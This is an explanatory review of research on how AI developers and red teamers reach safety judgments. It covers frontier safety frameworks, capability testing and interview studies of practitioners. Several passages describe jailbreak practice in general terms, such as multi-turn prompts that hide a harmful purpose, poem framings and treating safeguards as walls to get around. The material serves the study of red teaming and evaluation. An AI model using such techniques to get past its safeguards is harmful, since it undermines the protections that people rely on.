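# How AI Practitioners Reach Safety Judgments: Evidence from Interviews and Ethnography

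## What is a safety judgment, and how does procedure say it should be made?

A safety judgment is a person's or team's conclusion about whether an AI model, or one of its outputs, is acceptably safe. These judgments range from a contractor marking a chatbot's answer as harmful to a committee approving a model for public release after reviewing weeks of test results.

AI companies describe much of this work as formal procedure, meaning the steps, tests, thresholds and records they say they use to reach a conclusion. Since September 2023, a number of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies that name the capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and set out what it will do when a model reaches them. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

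Everyday practice is what practitioners do and say when they reach a safety judgment. Researchers have studied it by interviewing and observing engineers, product managers, red teamers (people who deliberately try to make an AI system fail) and responsible-AI staff, who raise ethical and safety concerns as part of their job or unofficially. Readers need to know the procedure to see where practice departs from it.

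### The formal sequence

Two documents describe most of the procedure. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains how developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It gives a field-wide view of members' practices, some of them still emerging, so it is good evidence of what developers think should happen but weak evidence of what any one team does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Together, the two documents give a sequence of six steps: name a dangerous capability, set a threshold, test the model, compare the result with the threshold, decide, and record.

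To name the capability, developers start with threat modelling. They work out, usually with outside specialists, how an attacker might cause severe harm and where a model could help. The dangers that appear most often in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Nine of the twelve frameworks then set capability thresholds, mostly in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Amazon uses "material uplift" beyond public research and internet search. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that METR compared, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic replaced that version with version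 3.0 in February 2026. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while the science is young.

xAI chose a number for part of its policy. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Nobody needs to argue about whether 4% is less than 5%. But someone at xAI had to pick the questions and the limit, and the figure measures how often the model answers, which is a different matter from how much an answer would help a weapon-maker.

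For the testing step the Forum describes three kinds of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already judged safe enough. It takes days.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill whose absence currently stops attackers, such as the ability to carry out laboratory work. For a model near a threshold it takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up.
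- A threat simulation assessment runs a harmless stand-in for a long stretch of the attack, for instance with novices who work either with the model or without it. It's the most realistic of the three, and the Forum calls it extremely resource intensive.

Developers may use these in order, from least to most resource-intensive, but the Forum says that real assessments often run them in parallel. Testers also commonly use a version of the model that refuses less, because refusals can hide what the model can do.

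Comparison involves relating numerical test results to a threshold written in words, which the Forum ranks among the hardest parts of a bottleneck assessment. The Forum offers some reference points. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level, developers can take that as evidence that the bottleneck still holds. Threat simulations can show which test scores are associated with real help. Where there is little direct evidence, developers rely on specialists' opinion and add a safety margin.

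Most developers keep the testers apart from the people who build the model, and some also keep them apart from the people who decide. According to the Forum, the decision-makers need the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the risk that remains. They also have to balance "competing organizational priorities", of which safety is only one. Developers then record the decision in an internal report, and often in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safety conclusions.

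### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer's framework sets its threshold for biological weapons at the point where the model "gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training". The testers choose two tests. One has 100 questions about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong. Specialists average 60 correct answers and the model gets 55.

The other test is a trial in which 40 science graduates attempt a harmless procedure that resembles part of the dangerous one. Twenty can use the model and twenty can use an ordinary internet search. The testers agree beforehand that the model passes if its group's success rate is at least 20 percentage points higher. Six people (30%) succeed with the model and five (25%) succeed without it. If the model gets 55% on one test and fails the other, has it crossed the threshold?

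The framework can't settle that. A person has to judge which tests to run, how to interpret mixed results, when there is enough evidence, and what to write down.

The choice of tests rested on a belief about what holds novices back, and that belief may be wrong. The Forum warns that a model that fails a bottleneck test may still help an attacker in untested ways. Another team might have tested help with obtaining materials, or let the model use the internet, and seen different scores. Someone also had to decide how much effort to spend drawing out the model's abilities, an afternoon of prompting, say, or weeks of extra training.

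Testers must then interpret the mixed results. On 100 questions, a score of 55% has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of about 45% to 65%, which includes the specialists' 60%. The interval around the trial's 5-point difference runs from about 23 points worse with the model to about 33 points better, so it includes both zero and the 20 points that would have counted as a pass. One tester may conclude that the model knows the facts but can't get a novice through the work, while another may conclude that the trial was too small to detect real help, and both would be reading the numbers correctly. The Forum cautions that a negative result in a simulation may reflect a weak experiment rather than a weak model.

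The team could keep testing, but narrowing the trial's interval to about 10 points either way would require roughly 150 people in each group, or 300 in all, compared with the 40 who took part. That could take months. For models near a threshold, the Forum's advice leans towards more testing, because missing a danger is worse than running an extra test. A developer can also stop testing and add precautionary safeguards, as if the model had crossed the threshold. Neither option settles how much evidence is enough to call the model safe.

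The last step is to record the judgment. An entry reading "Below expert level on troubleshooting; no significant benefit in a controlled trial" would be accurate, but a longer one could also give the intervals, the colleagues' disagreement and the tests that the team considered and dropped. The Forum lists error margins and the reasons behind a threshold among the things that reports *may* include. Some developers preregister their tests, writing down the methods and scoring rules beforehand so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The Forum thinks this is sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover the flaws in an experiment only while running it.

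### Rules, plans and what people do

Two careful teams could take these results through the same six steps and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a rule. Several older ideas from outside AI help describe how teams decide when the rules allow either conclusion.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in his 1966 book The Tacit Dimension. His example was that people can recognise one face among a thousand but usually can't say how. A biologist in the invented case might rightly sense that the model's 55 correct answers were the easy ones without being able to state the rule she applied. A reviewer would then have nothing to check, whether she was right or wrong.

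In her 1987 book Plans and Situated Actions, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people use a plan as a resource for action and do not execute it like a script. A canoeist above a set of rapids plans a route down, but once in the water she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The plan was useful if it put her in a good position to start. On this view, a tester who changes a protocol halfway through has not necessarily done anything wrong.

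Safety researchers make a related distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Work as imagined is what people assume about how work should go, and work as done is how people actually do it, in one case or routinely (Hollnagel, 2017, *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*). Hollnagel popularised the distinction but traces it to French ergonomics of the 1950s. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) give a hospital example in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*. Emergency staff who read and applied all fifty or more pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

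Hollnagel thinks the gap is widest when people imagine somebody else's work, because they write the procedure at a different place and time and hear little about how it turned out. He treats the gap as information about the conditions people work under, and doesn't want managers to close it by force. Hollnagel and colleagues go further and argue that things usually go right because staff adjust their work to circumstances.

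That optimism only partly applies to AI testing. Hospital staff often see whether an adjustment worked, but a team that wrongly concludes that a model can't help a weapon-maker may not find out for years, or at all. An adjustment that went badly can therefore look the same to the team as one that went well.

Sociologists of organisations are less charitable about such gaps, which they call decoupling. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate while daily work goes on much as before. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a charity writes a strategic plan because a funder requires it and then never opens it. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation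 carries out the practice, but the practice does not achieve its purpose.

The meaning of "means-ends decoupling" has shifted slightly. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, illustrate it with office recycling, which staff may do faithfully although it contributes little to the organisation's main goal. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, apply it to efforts that miss their own target, such as a research consortium that spent heavily on a joint project and still failed. They also argue that closer monitoring pushes organisations from policy-practice decoupling towards means-ends decoupling, because a firm whose compliance is checked by outsiders will follow its policy whether or not the policy works.

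Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, apply both kinds of decoupling to red teaming. Policy-practice decoupling occurs when a company announces safety tests and skips them, and means-ends decoupling occurs when it runs every test but the tests miss the dangerous behaviour. An auditor with access to the files could catch skipped tests, but ineffective tests are harder to find because they would leave a complete set of files.

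### How researchers study judgments

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares questions but leaves room to follow up on what the participant says. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked participants to suggest others, which is called snowball sampling. Ethnography takes longer because the researcher spends weeks or months watching people work. It also requires the employer's permission, and few outsiders have studied the largest AI laboratories this way. Many researchers sort the resulting transcripts or field notes by thematic analysis, in which they attach short labels to passages, group the labels into broader themes, and check the themes against the original text. For example, they might label the remark "we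 just had a feeling it was fine" as "intuition" and group it under a theme about how teams decide to stop testing.

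## Who has been interviewed or observed, and how much can such studies reveal?

Four interview studies, with a total of 84 participants, are among the main sources on how practitioners judge the AI systems they work on. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with people who write or reuse datasets of attack prompts, which testers run against a language model to see whether it produces harmful output. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with people who build products on models that other companies trained. Ren and colleagues interviewed red teamers in China. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with responsible-AI staff in late 2019, so it describes the industry three years before ChatGPT came out.

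| Study | Year | Method | Participants | Their jobs | Where they worked | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarado Garcia and colleagues | 2026 | Semi-structured interviews, 40–60 minutes | 22 | 15 PhD students, 2 research engineers, a research scientist, a postdoc, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high-school student | Eight countries; 9 people in the US | Datasets for red teaming language models |
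| van der Maden and colleagues | 2026 | Semi-structured interviews, 45–60 minutes | 19 | 6 research professionals, 4 designers, 4 software engineers, 3 data scientists, 2 marketers | Startups to Fortune 500 companies | Products built on existing language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools |
| Ren and colleagues | 2025 | Semi-structured interviews, 46 minutes on average | 17 | 5 internal and 2 outsourced red teamers, 3 engineers who also red team, 5 university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert | China | Generative AI for e-commerce, schools, social media, therapy and other uses |
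| Rakova and colleagues | 2021 | Semi-structured interviews, mostly 60–90 minutes | 26 | 6 product managers, 4 engineers, 4 policy staff, 3 legal staff, 3 researchers, 6 others | 19 organisations; 21 people in the US | Fairness and accountability of machine-learning products |

These people made different kinds of judgments. The product builders mostly asked whether a tool was good enough for its purpose, and safety was only part of that. It could be a large part for a system that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, where one wrong word might reverse a diagnosis.

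Two other studies combined interviews with surveys, and van der Maden and colleagues summarise both. Before the boom in language models that began in 2022, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 people and surveyed 61 about how they evaluate machine-written text. Most were academics. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 26 people and collected 332 survey responses at Microsoft, where teams were adding language models to software. That is the largest of these samples from inside a big technology company, but it covers only that company's product teams.

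### Who is missing

The largest gap in who has been studied is people in industry who test models for severe dangers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues started from public datasets and papers and found 107 suitable projects. Of these, 39 came from universities alone, 34 from universities and companies together, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. The researchers ranked the people behind these projects by downloads, GitHub stars and citations, then worked down the list, sending 76 invitations, 16 of them to people in industry. Of the 22 who accepted, three worked in industry and 15 were PhD students.

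Three of 16 industry practitioners said yes (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Most of the loss happened earlier, because a red team that never publishes a dataset could not get onto the list. The selection criteria also excluded projects centred on security exploits or code generation, which removes much of the work on cyberattacks.

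The sample in China is closer to commercial work but very junior. Ren and colleagues report that participants were 26 on average and that more than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Only two were women. The researchers used the first two interviews to develop the questions, so many of the study's counts are out of 15 rather than 17. Participants named fields including racial and religious bias, fashion, geology and school education, but none named biological weapons.

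None of the four studies was designed to reach the people who approve the release of a frontier model. They provide some evidence about the testers in a case like the hypothetical one with mixed test results, but very little about the people who make the final decision.

Research on people is also rare in the AI safety literature as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers classed as safety research, 1.1% (about 24) used human studies, compared with 10.5% of the 4,226 papers on AI ethics.

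The 1.1% figure has errors in both directions. "Human studies" can include any research on people, such as an experiment with chatbot users, so the share about people who build or test AI must be smaller. But a language model reading only an abstract will miss interviews mentioned only in the body of the paper. The count also defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and its ten conferences don't include the human-computer interaction venues where all four studies in the table appeared. Silva's count is good evidence that the conferences where most safety research appears seldom publish studies of people, but it doesn't show how many such studies exist.

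### Why access is hard

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that industry red teaming often happens in proprietary or confidential settings. Companies have reason to keep researchers out, because an outsider who sat with a red team might see an unreleased model and attacks that still work against a released one. Access to university teams is no easier, since they usually keep their projects confidential until publication.

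The title of *Nose to Glass*, a 2020 position paper, describes researchers who have not been invited into a laboratory and stand with their noses pressed against its window. The paper argues for long-term observation inside AI laboratories and lists the obstacles. A laboratory has to decide whether its material is too sensitive for a visitor to see and whether it has time to host one. The visitor needs enough technical knowledge to follow the work, and acquiring it can take a long stay. People with power can also refuse outside scrutiny.

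Individual practitioners have their own reasons for caution in interviews. Rakova and colleagues let participants choose whether to be recorded, and only 11 of the 26 interviews were. The researchers took notes during the rest, and several participants asked to check the notes before they were used, to make sure that nobody could identify them. Some interviewees' tone of voice changed noticeably when they were asked about ethical tensions or accountability. Some had left their organisations by the time the paper was submitted in October 2020.

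Such caution can leave useful evidence out of a study. Written notes include only what the interviewer chose to record, and participants who review them can remove informative details along with identifying ones. Because a large company may have only one person in a given role, protecting that person can mean omitting facts readers need to judge the account, such as which product it concerned.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what stops them from studying people. Respondents rated each barrier from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average rating, 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Ethics compliance averaged 1.0 and worries about career impact 0.9.

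In interviews, researchers described how cost and time limit human-subject and field studies. One had a complete proposal for a neuroscience-based study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, and described a colleague who was running large studies with human subjects but wanted to go back to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) because "you can spend a few months and get a good result". A third said that field studies depend on partnerships and may take ten times as long while being smaller in scale.

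Institutions also create obstacles. Universities have boards that review the ethics of research on people, but interviewees in industry and non-profits said their organisations had no formal process for this. One manager at a non-profit worked around the problem by paying for student fellowships at universities. Some junior researchers had advisers who opposed working with human subjects or saw no value in it.

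Technical researchers favored human methods over computational ones by a smaller margin than did sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Still, respondents across disciplines valued research on people more than their current practice reflected, and they wanted to do field studies more than laboratory studies.

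Bo and colleagues asked about all research on people, though, not only studies of practitioners. A researcher can recruit chatbot users by advertising online, but needs a company's consent to observe its safety team. The 1.8 for lack of participants therefore probably understates the problem for studies like those in the table. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference and their own networks, and they acknowledge that industry is underrepresented. Fourteen of the 17 interviewees were academics and one worked in industry. They also suspect that the people who volunteered already liked human research, so the strongest sceptics may be absent.

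### What people can tell an interviewer

Interviews are good at drawing out reasons. A researcher who watches a tester delete a prompt from a dataset may not know whether the prompt was a duplicate, looked too tame, or would have cost too much to run. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly for this reason, arguing that observation limits how well a researcher can learn the assumptions and trade-offs behind a choice. This overstates the contrast, because ethnographers usually ask questions while they watch. A stronger argument for interviews is that they can cover more places. Their 22 interviews took about 18 and a half hours and spanned eight countries. Fieldwork at that many sites would cost far more.

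People simplify their past decisions when they describe them. A tester might spend an afternoon trying out a medical chatbot, feel uneasy about some of its answers on drug doses, then run a benchmark, get a good score and approve the system. If an interviewer asks six months later how she decided, she will probably describe the benchmark, since it has a name and a score, and may not mention her unease. She could leave it out without lying, because much of what she knew that afternoon was tacit, and an interview collects only what people can put into words.

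This kind of tidying makes practice look closer to procedure than it was, so participants have less reason to invent unflattering details about their own work. One of the product builders told van der Maden and colleagues that the team's way of evaluating was "not at all scientific", which is more convincing than a claim to rigour would have been. The same reasoning doesn't apply to complaints about other people. Many of the responsible-AI staff whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed were pressing their employers to change, and 11 of the 26 did the work in their own time. Their frustration may have been justified, but their managers might describe the same meetings differently, and the study includes only one side.

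Observation would help with two limits of interviews. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded what people say they do, and suggest that ethnography could reveal where this differs from practice, particularly in informal habits such as the vibe check (trying a system by hand and forming an overall impression of it). *Nose to Glass* adds that interviews usually reach one person at a time, although teams build AI. An interviewer hears one member's version of a disagreement, while a researcher observing the team can see who objected, who changed the subject, and whether anyone raised the issue again the next week.

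Safety researchers have long done this kind of fieldwork in dangerous industries, including oil, chemicals, aviation and nuclear power. As of 2020, *Nose to Glass* found less research on the daily work of people developing AI systems than on what happened when organisations tried to use finished ones.

Observation also has weaknesses. People may behave more carefully when someone is taking notes. A fieldworker usually sees only one or two sites, so it's hard to tell the habits of a profession from those of one office. And the companies that agree to host a researcher may be the ones with the least to hide, which would make industry practice look better than it is.

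### Asking about published work

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tried to limit tidied-up recollections without observing anyone. Before each interview, they read the participant's papers and dataset cards, the short descriptions that accompany datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face. They based their questions on that work, asking participants to explain particular decisions and the difficulties they had met. It's harder to give a vague or idealised answer about "how we usually do it" when the interviewer has read the dataset's description and asks why it has these categories of harm and not others.

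Interviewing practitioners about a paper they have published gives the conversation a concrete subject and lets the interviewer notice when an answer conflicts with the published record. It can't recover what the record left out. A paper is a tidy account written after the fact to persuade reviewers, and it rarely lists the prompts that the team threw away or mentions that two authors disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. Asking about the paper may even prompt participants to repeat its justification, and by then they also have a public position to defend.

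This method also works only with people who publish, which helps explain the makeup of the sample. The equivalent for a company red team would be to build questions on its internal test reports, which an outsider would need the company's permission to read.

### Who agrees to talk, and who does the asking

Each recruitment method favours certain people. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, and warn that this may have brought in people who already cared about evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. Ren and colleagues used snowball sampling, which helps researchers reach a small and guarded profession, but people tend to recommend colleagues and friends, who may have learned the job in the same place.

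Researchers who work for AI companies can avoid some of the access problem. Nahar and colleagues collected hundreds of responses within Microsoft, far more than any of the four interview studies collected. But employees may hesitate to criticise a project to a researcher from their own company, and the company has an interest in which findings are published. A non-profit manager whom Bo and colleagues interviewed worried about evidence from AI companies in general, because these companies have business reasons to present their models as robust.

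Rakova and colleagues found a partial way round this. They worked at Accenture, Spotify and the non-profit Partnership on AI, and interviewed people from 19 organisations. They put effort into building trust before and after the interviews, and believed this led to more open discussion. People may well speak more freely to someone who knows the job, but an insider may not ask about things that everyone in the industry takes for granted.

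The researchers' training affects the results too. Everyone who wrote the red-teaming dataset study had formal training in human-computer interaction, a field that has long argued for paying attention to users and context, and they concluded that practitioners overlook both. That may be correct, and they state their backgrounds openly, but a team of security engineers could have read the same transcripts and raised different concerns.

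### Small samples and "saturation"

Interview studies can show that something happens, but they are much less able to show how often. If one red teamer gives a believable account of a manager stopping a test, then this happens in at least one place. Ren and colleagues report that 12 of 15 participants worked mainly with text-based models. If those 15 were a random sample of red teamers in China, the share among all red teamers there could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. They were not a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater. Phrases such as "most participants" describe only the people in the study.

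Researchers often justify a small sample by saying that it reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped recruiting when they judged they had reached it, and van der Maden and colleagues stopped when patterns repeated and new participants added little. This is a sensible rule for stopping, and it supports the claim that more interviews with similar people, using similar questions, would probably turn up few new themes.

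Repeated themes across 22 interviews don't show that those themes are common among practitioners, or that the accounts are accurate, since 22 people can all remember events as neater than they were. Recruiting can also cause repetition. If participants trained in the same field or recommended one another, their answers will start to repeat sooner than those of a more varied group.

It also does not cover groups that the study barely reached. If one in ten practitioners would mention a certain practice when asked, the chance that it never comes up in 22 independent interviews is about 10% (0.9²²). If only people in industry would mention it, and only one in ten of them, the chance of missing it with three industry participants is about 73% (0.9³).

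## How do red teamers decide what counts as harm?

A red teamer has to decide whether each response to an attack prompt is harmful. These decisions determine the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that drew a response someone judged harmful. Researchers use this rate to compare attacks, models and defences, so their comparisons depend on these judgments.

In one study, researchers at Anthropic let red teamers judge for themselves what counted as harmful. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US, who made 38,961 attacks on the company's language models. The researchers instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics. After each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. The researchers didn't define "harmful", which they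 considered a complex and subjective concept.

The researchers then found that people who read the same conversation often disagreed about whether the attack had worked. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rated how well each attacker had done at making the assistant say something bad, on the same scale from 0 to 4 that the attackers had used to rate themselves. Agreement among attackers and reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no, and to 0.55 when the attackers' own ratings were also dropped. The wording of the question probably caused some of the disagreement, because it mixed the harm in the answer with the skill of the attacker.

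Anthropic trained a scoring model on the choices workers made without a definition of harm, and used its scores to make chatbots less harmful. Roughly 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so their sense of harm probably had a large influence. The company also published the conversations, which became one of the most widely used red-teaming datasets.

### Searching for attacks

Anyone who reuses a red-teaming dataset can start work without asking what harm is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their 22 participants, who create or reuse these datasets, saw red teaming as a search through all the prompts a person could write, a view that makes it easy to skip that question. One called the set of possible prompts "a giant space" that nobody could ever cross. These participants cared about attack success rate, coverage (how much of the space their prompts reached) and diversity,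 since a thousand prompts that differ by a word or two reach very little of it. One also worried about efficiency, because every query to a commercial model costs money.

The other two saw red teaming as the detection of bad content. One looked for chatbots that contradicted themselves during a conversation. The other studied users who tried to trick a chatbot into hate speech, and treated the work much like ordinary hate-speech detection. People who work this way first label examples as harmful or harmless, then measure how well a system matches the labels. They often use an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were harmful with the share of harmful examples that were flagged.

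In detection, the judgment about harm is in the labels, which someone has to settle first because the score measures agreement with them. Searchers make that judgment when they define what counts as a successful attack. But the interesting technical problem is how to find attacks efficiently, so it's tempting to borrow someone else's definition of success.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They say people from reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) treat red teaming as search, while people from natural language processing treat it as classification. Their numbers fit this only loosely. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing and only four in machine learning or reinforcement learning, yet 20 took the search view. Many of those 20 must have learned it elsewhere, perhaps from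 the papers they were trying to improve on. Most were new to the field, and none of those who gave a figure had been red teaming for much more than two years.

The search view may also help explain why 19 of the 22 tested only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, which are easy to generate and count. A participant who studied longer conversations pointed out that these tests miss cases where a model may refuse a direct request for bomb-making instructions and then give them after several turns in which the user hides the purpose.

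People who attack models by hand describe the search as messier. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were doing this in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. Many had jobs in technology, but most attacked models in their own time. One described entering "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two. Another compared the work to alchemy because he was mixing things without knowing why any of it worked. He rejected the word "toolbox", since people know what a tool does before they pick it up.

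Inie and colleagues describe an alchemist mindset among red teamers. Participants mostly worked out their approach during the attack, adjusting each prompt to the model's last answer, much as Suchman's canoeist responds to the current. Except for the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack. The researchers asked participants to share their screens and attack a model live in order to uncover tacit knowledge.

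Red teamers had no clear rule for when to stop. They stopped when the output was "good enough", which depended on why they were red teaming. Professionals were looking for ways a model could fail, while hobbyists often just wanted it to obey. One participant got a model to explain how to raise the dead by asking for a poem, which fully met the hobbyists' standard but harmed nobody. Participants most often compared a model to a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to get past. Someone who thinks of a model this way can count getting past its safeguards as a success without asking whether the output is harmful.

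These interviews are old by the standards of the field, and the participants were people who posted their attacks online. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how a company's red team works today. They better support the more general point that a person can be skilled at breaking a model without having a settled view of which breaks matter.

### Borrowed definitions

Ten participants in the dataset study reused existing datasets. Some had little choice because few datasets existed when they started. Another chose a dataset that earlier papers had used, so that the results could be compared fairly. That is a good scientific reason, but reuse also spreads the earlier team's idea of harm with each new paper.

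Two participants took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of 500 prompts in which harm means breaking a model's safety constraints. A test built on that definition will tend to miss harms that developers never thought to forbid. Another participant used BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs sorted into 14 categories of harm. Others adopted definitions built into software. One used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in conversations, then kept only those whose answers a second program, Llama Guard, classed as harmful. The test therefore left out anything that either program missed. Another, who used a classifier for offensive dialogue, said he had "inherited" his definition of toxicity from the paper that introduced the classifier.

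Reusing existing datasets also affects how much each harm counts. The participant who used BeaverTails complained that most of its harmful requests were rewordings of one another, and another participant said much the same of AdvBench. If 30 of 100 prompts reword a single request, one decision about that request can move the attack success rate by 30 percentage points.

Red teamers add their own rankings of harm to what they inherit. One participant filled most of his dataset with requests for illegal advice, which he thought "most important and most straightforward", and included fewer about fake celebrity news because he considered that less severe. Fake news about a politician in the week before an election might do more damage than advice on shoplifting, though many people would agree with his ranking. A reader who sees only the final success rate can't tell that somebody made this choice.

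Another participant deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, because their labels didn't match his understanding of copyright violation. He may well have been right, but his success rate and that of a team using the full set would come from different tests, even though both would be called HarmBench.

Red teamers who create a dataset from scratch still have to decide what counts as harm. One team collected examples of stigma from people and papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. One participant fixed 22 categories of risk before his sessions began, while another collected real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and sorted them into six groups afterwards. Fixed categories are easier to repeat and compare, but they leave no obvious place for a harm nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can catch such a harm, though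 the result depends more on who does the sorting.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that participants rarely questioned the definitions they got from datasets. The deleted copyright prompts are an informative exception because the participant had read them closely enough to disagree with them.

### What the instructions ask for

A company that hires red teamers has to tell them what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never stated what would count as harmful, while others listed categories with criteria for each.

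They then tested whether such differences matter. They took five real sets of instructions, written for people by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for step-by-step instructions for making ricin, a poison.

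A language model acting as the attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, and an automatic method refined them. The researchers used the prompts in 22,500 attacks against five models and had 20,812 answers after discarding failed runs. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer out of 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a successful attack.

| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
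|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The averages for detail hide differences between types of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, falling from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, the success rate dropped and then rose to its highest point, 22.7%, when the instructions were most specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five openly available models they attacked, broad requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the ricin version.

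The study counted mild and severe successes equally, and an attacker asked for "physical harm" can choose an easier target than one asked for a poison, so this result is not a reason to write vague instructions. A developer worried about poisons would learn more from the 5.3% figure.

The researchers controlled only the area of harm and the degree of detail. The examples and definitions were already in the original instructions, so the 7-point gap for examples compares some organisations' instructions with others', and other differences between them could have contributed. The effect of defining harm also has the weakest statistical support (p = 0.042).

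Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The first figure comes from only three areas of harm, so it could easily be different with others. The basic result is firmer, because the main patterns held when they repeated the experiment with an unnamed commercial frontier model, first as attacker and then as target. An organisation that finds few harms of some type may have a safe model, or its instructions may have steered attackers toward other types.

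No one has tested whether people respond to wording in the same way as language models do. People may ignore a badly written brief, use their own experience, or ask a colleague what it means. They may also follow it more faithfully than a language model would, particularly if they are paid by the task. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace studies of people.

### Answers that are hard to classify

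Even with a definition in hand, red teamers meet answers that don't fit it. Participants in the dataset study described several.

A prompt that breaks one model may fail on another. It may also succeed once and fail when the tester repeats it, because language models choose their words partly at random. Inie and colleagues heard about people who generate 100 answers to a prompt, get 12 toxic ones, and call the model "12% toxic". Another tester might try the same prompt on the same model ten times and record a success if any answer is toxic. At a 12% chance per try, that tester would record a success about 72% of the time.

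Other answers are only partly harmful. Some begin with a refusal and then comply, and others are long and harmless except for one dangerous paragraph. A tester has to decide whether to judge the whole answer or its worst part.

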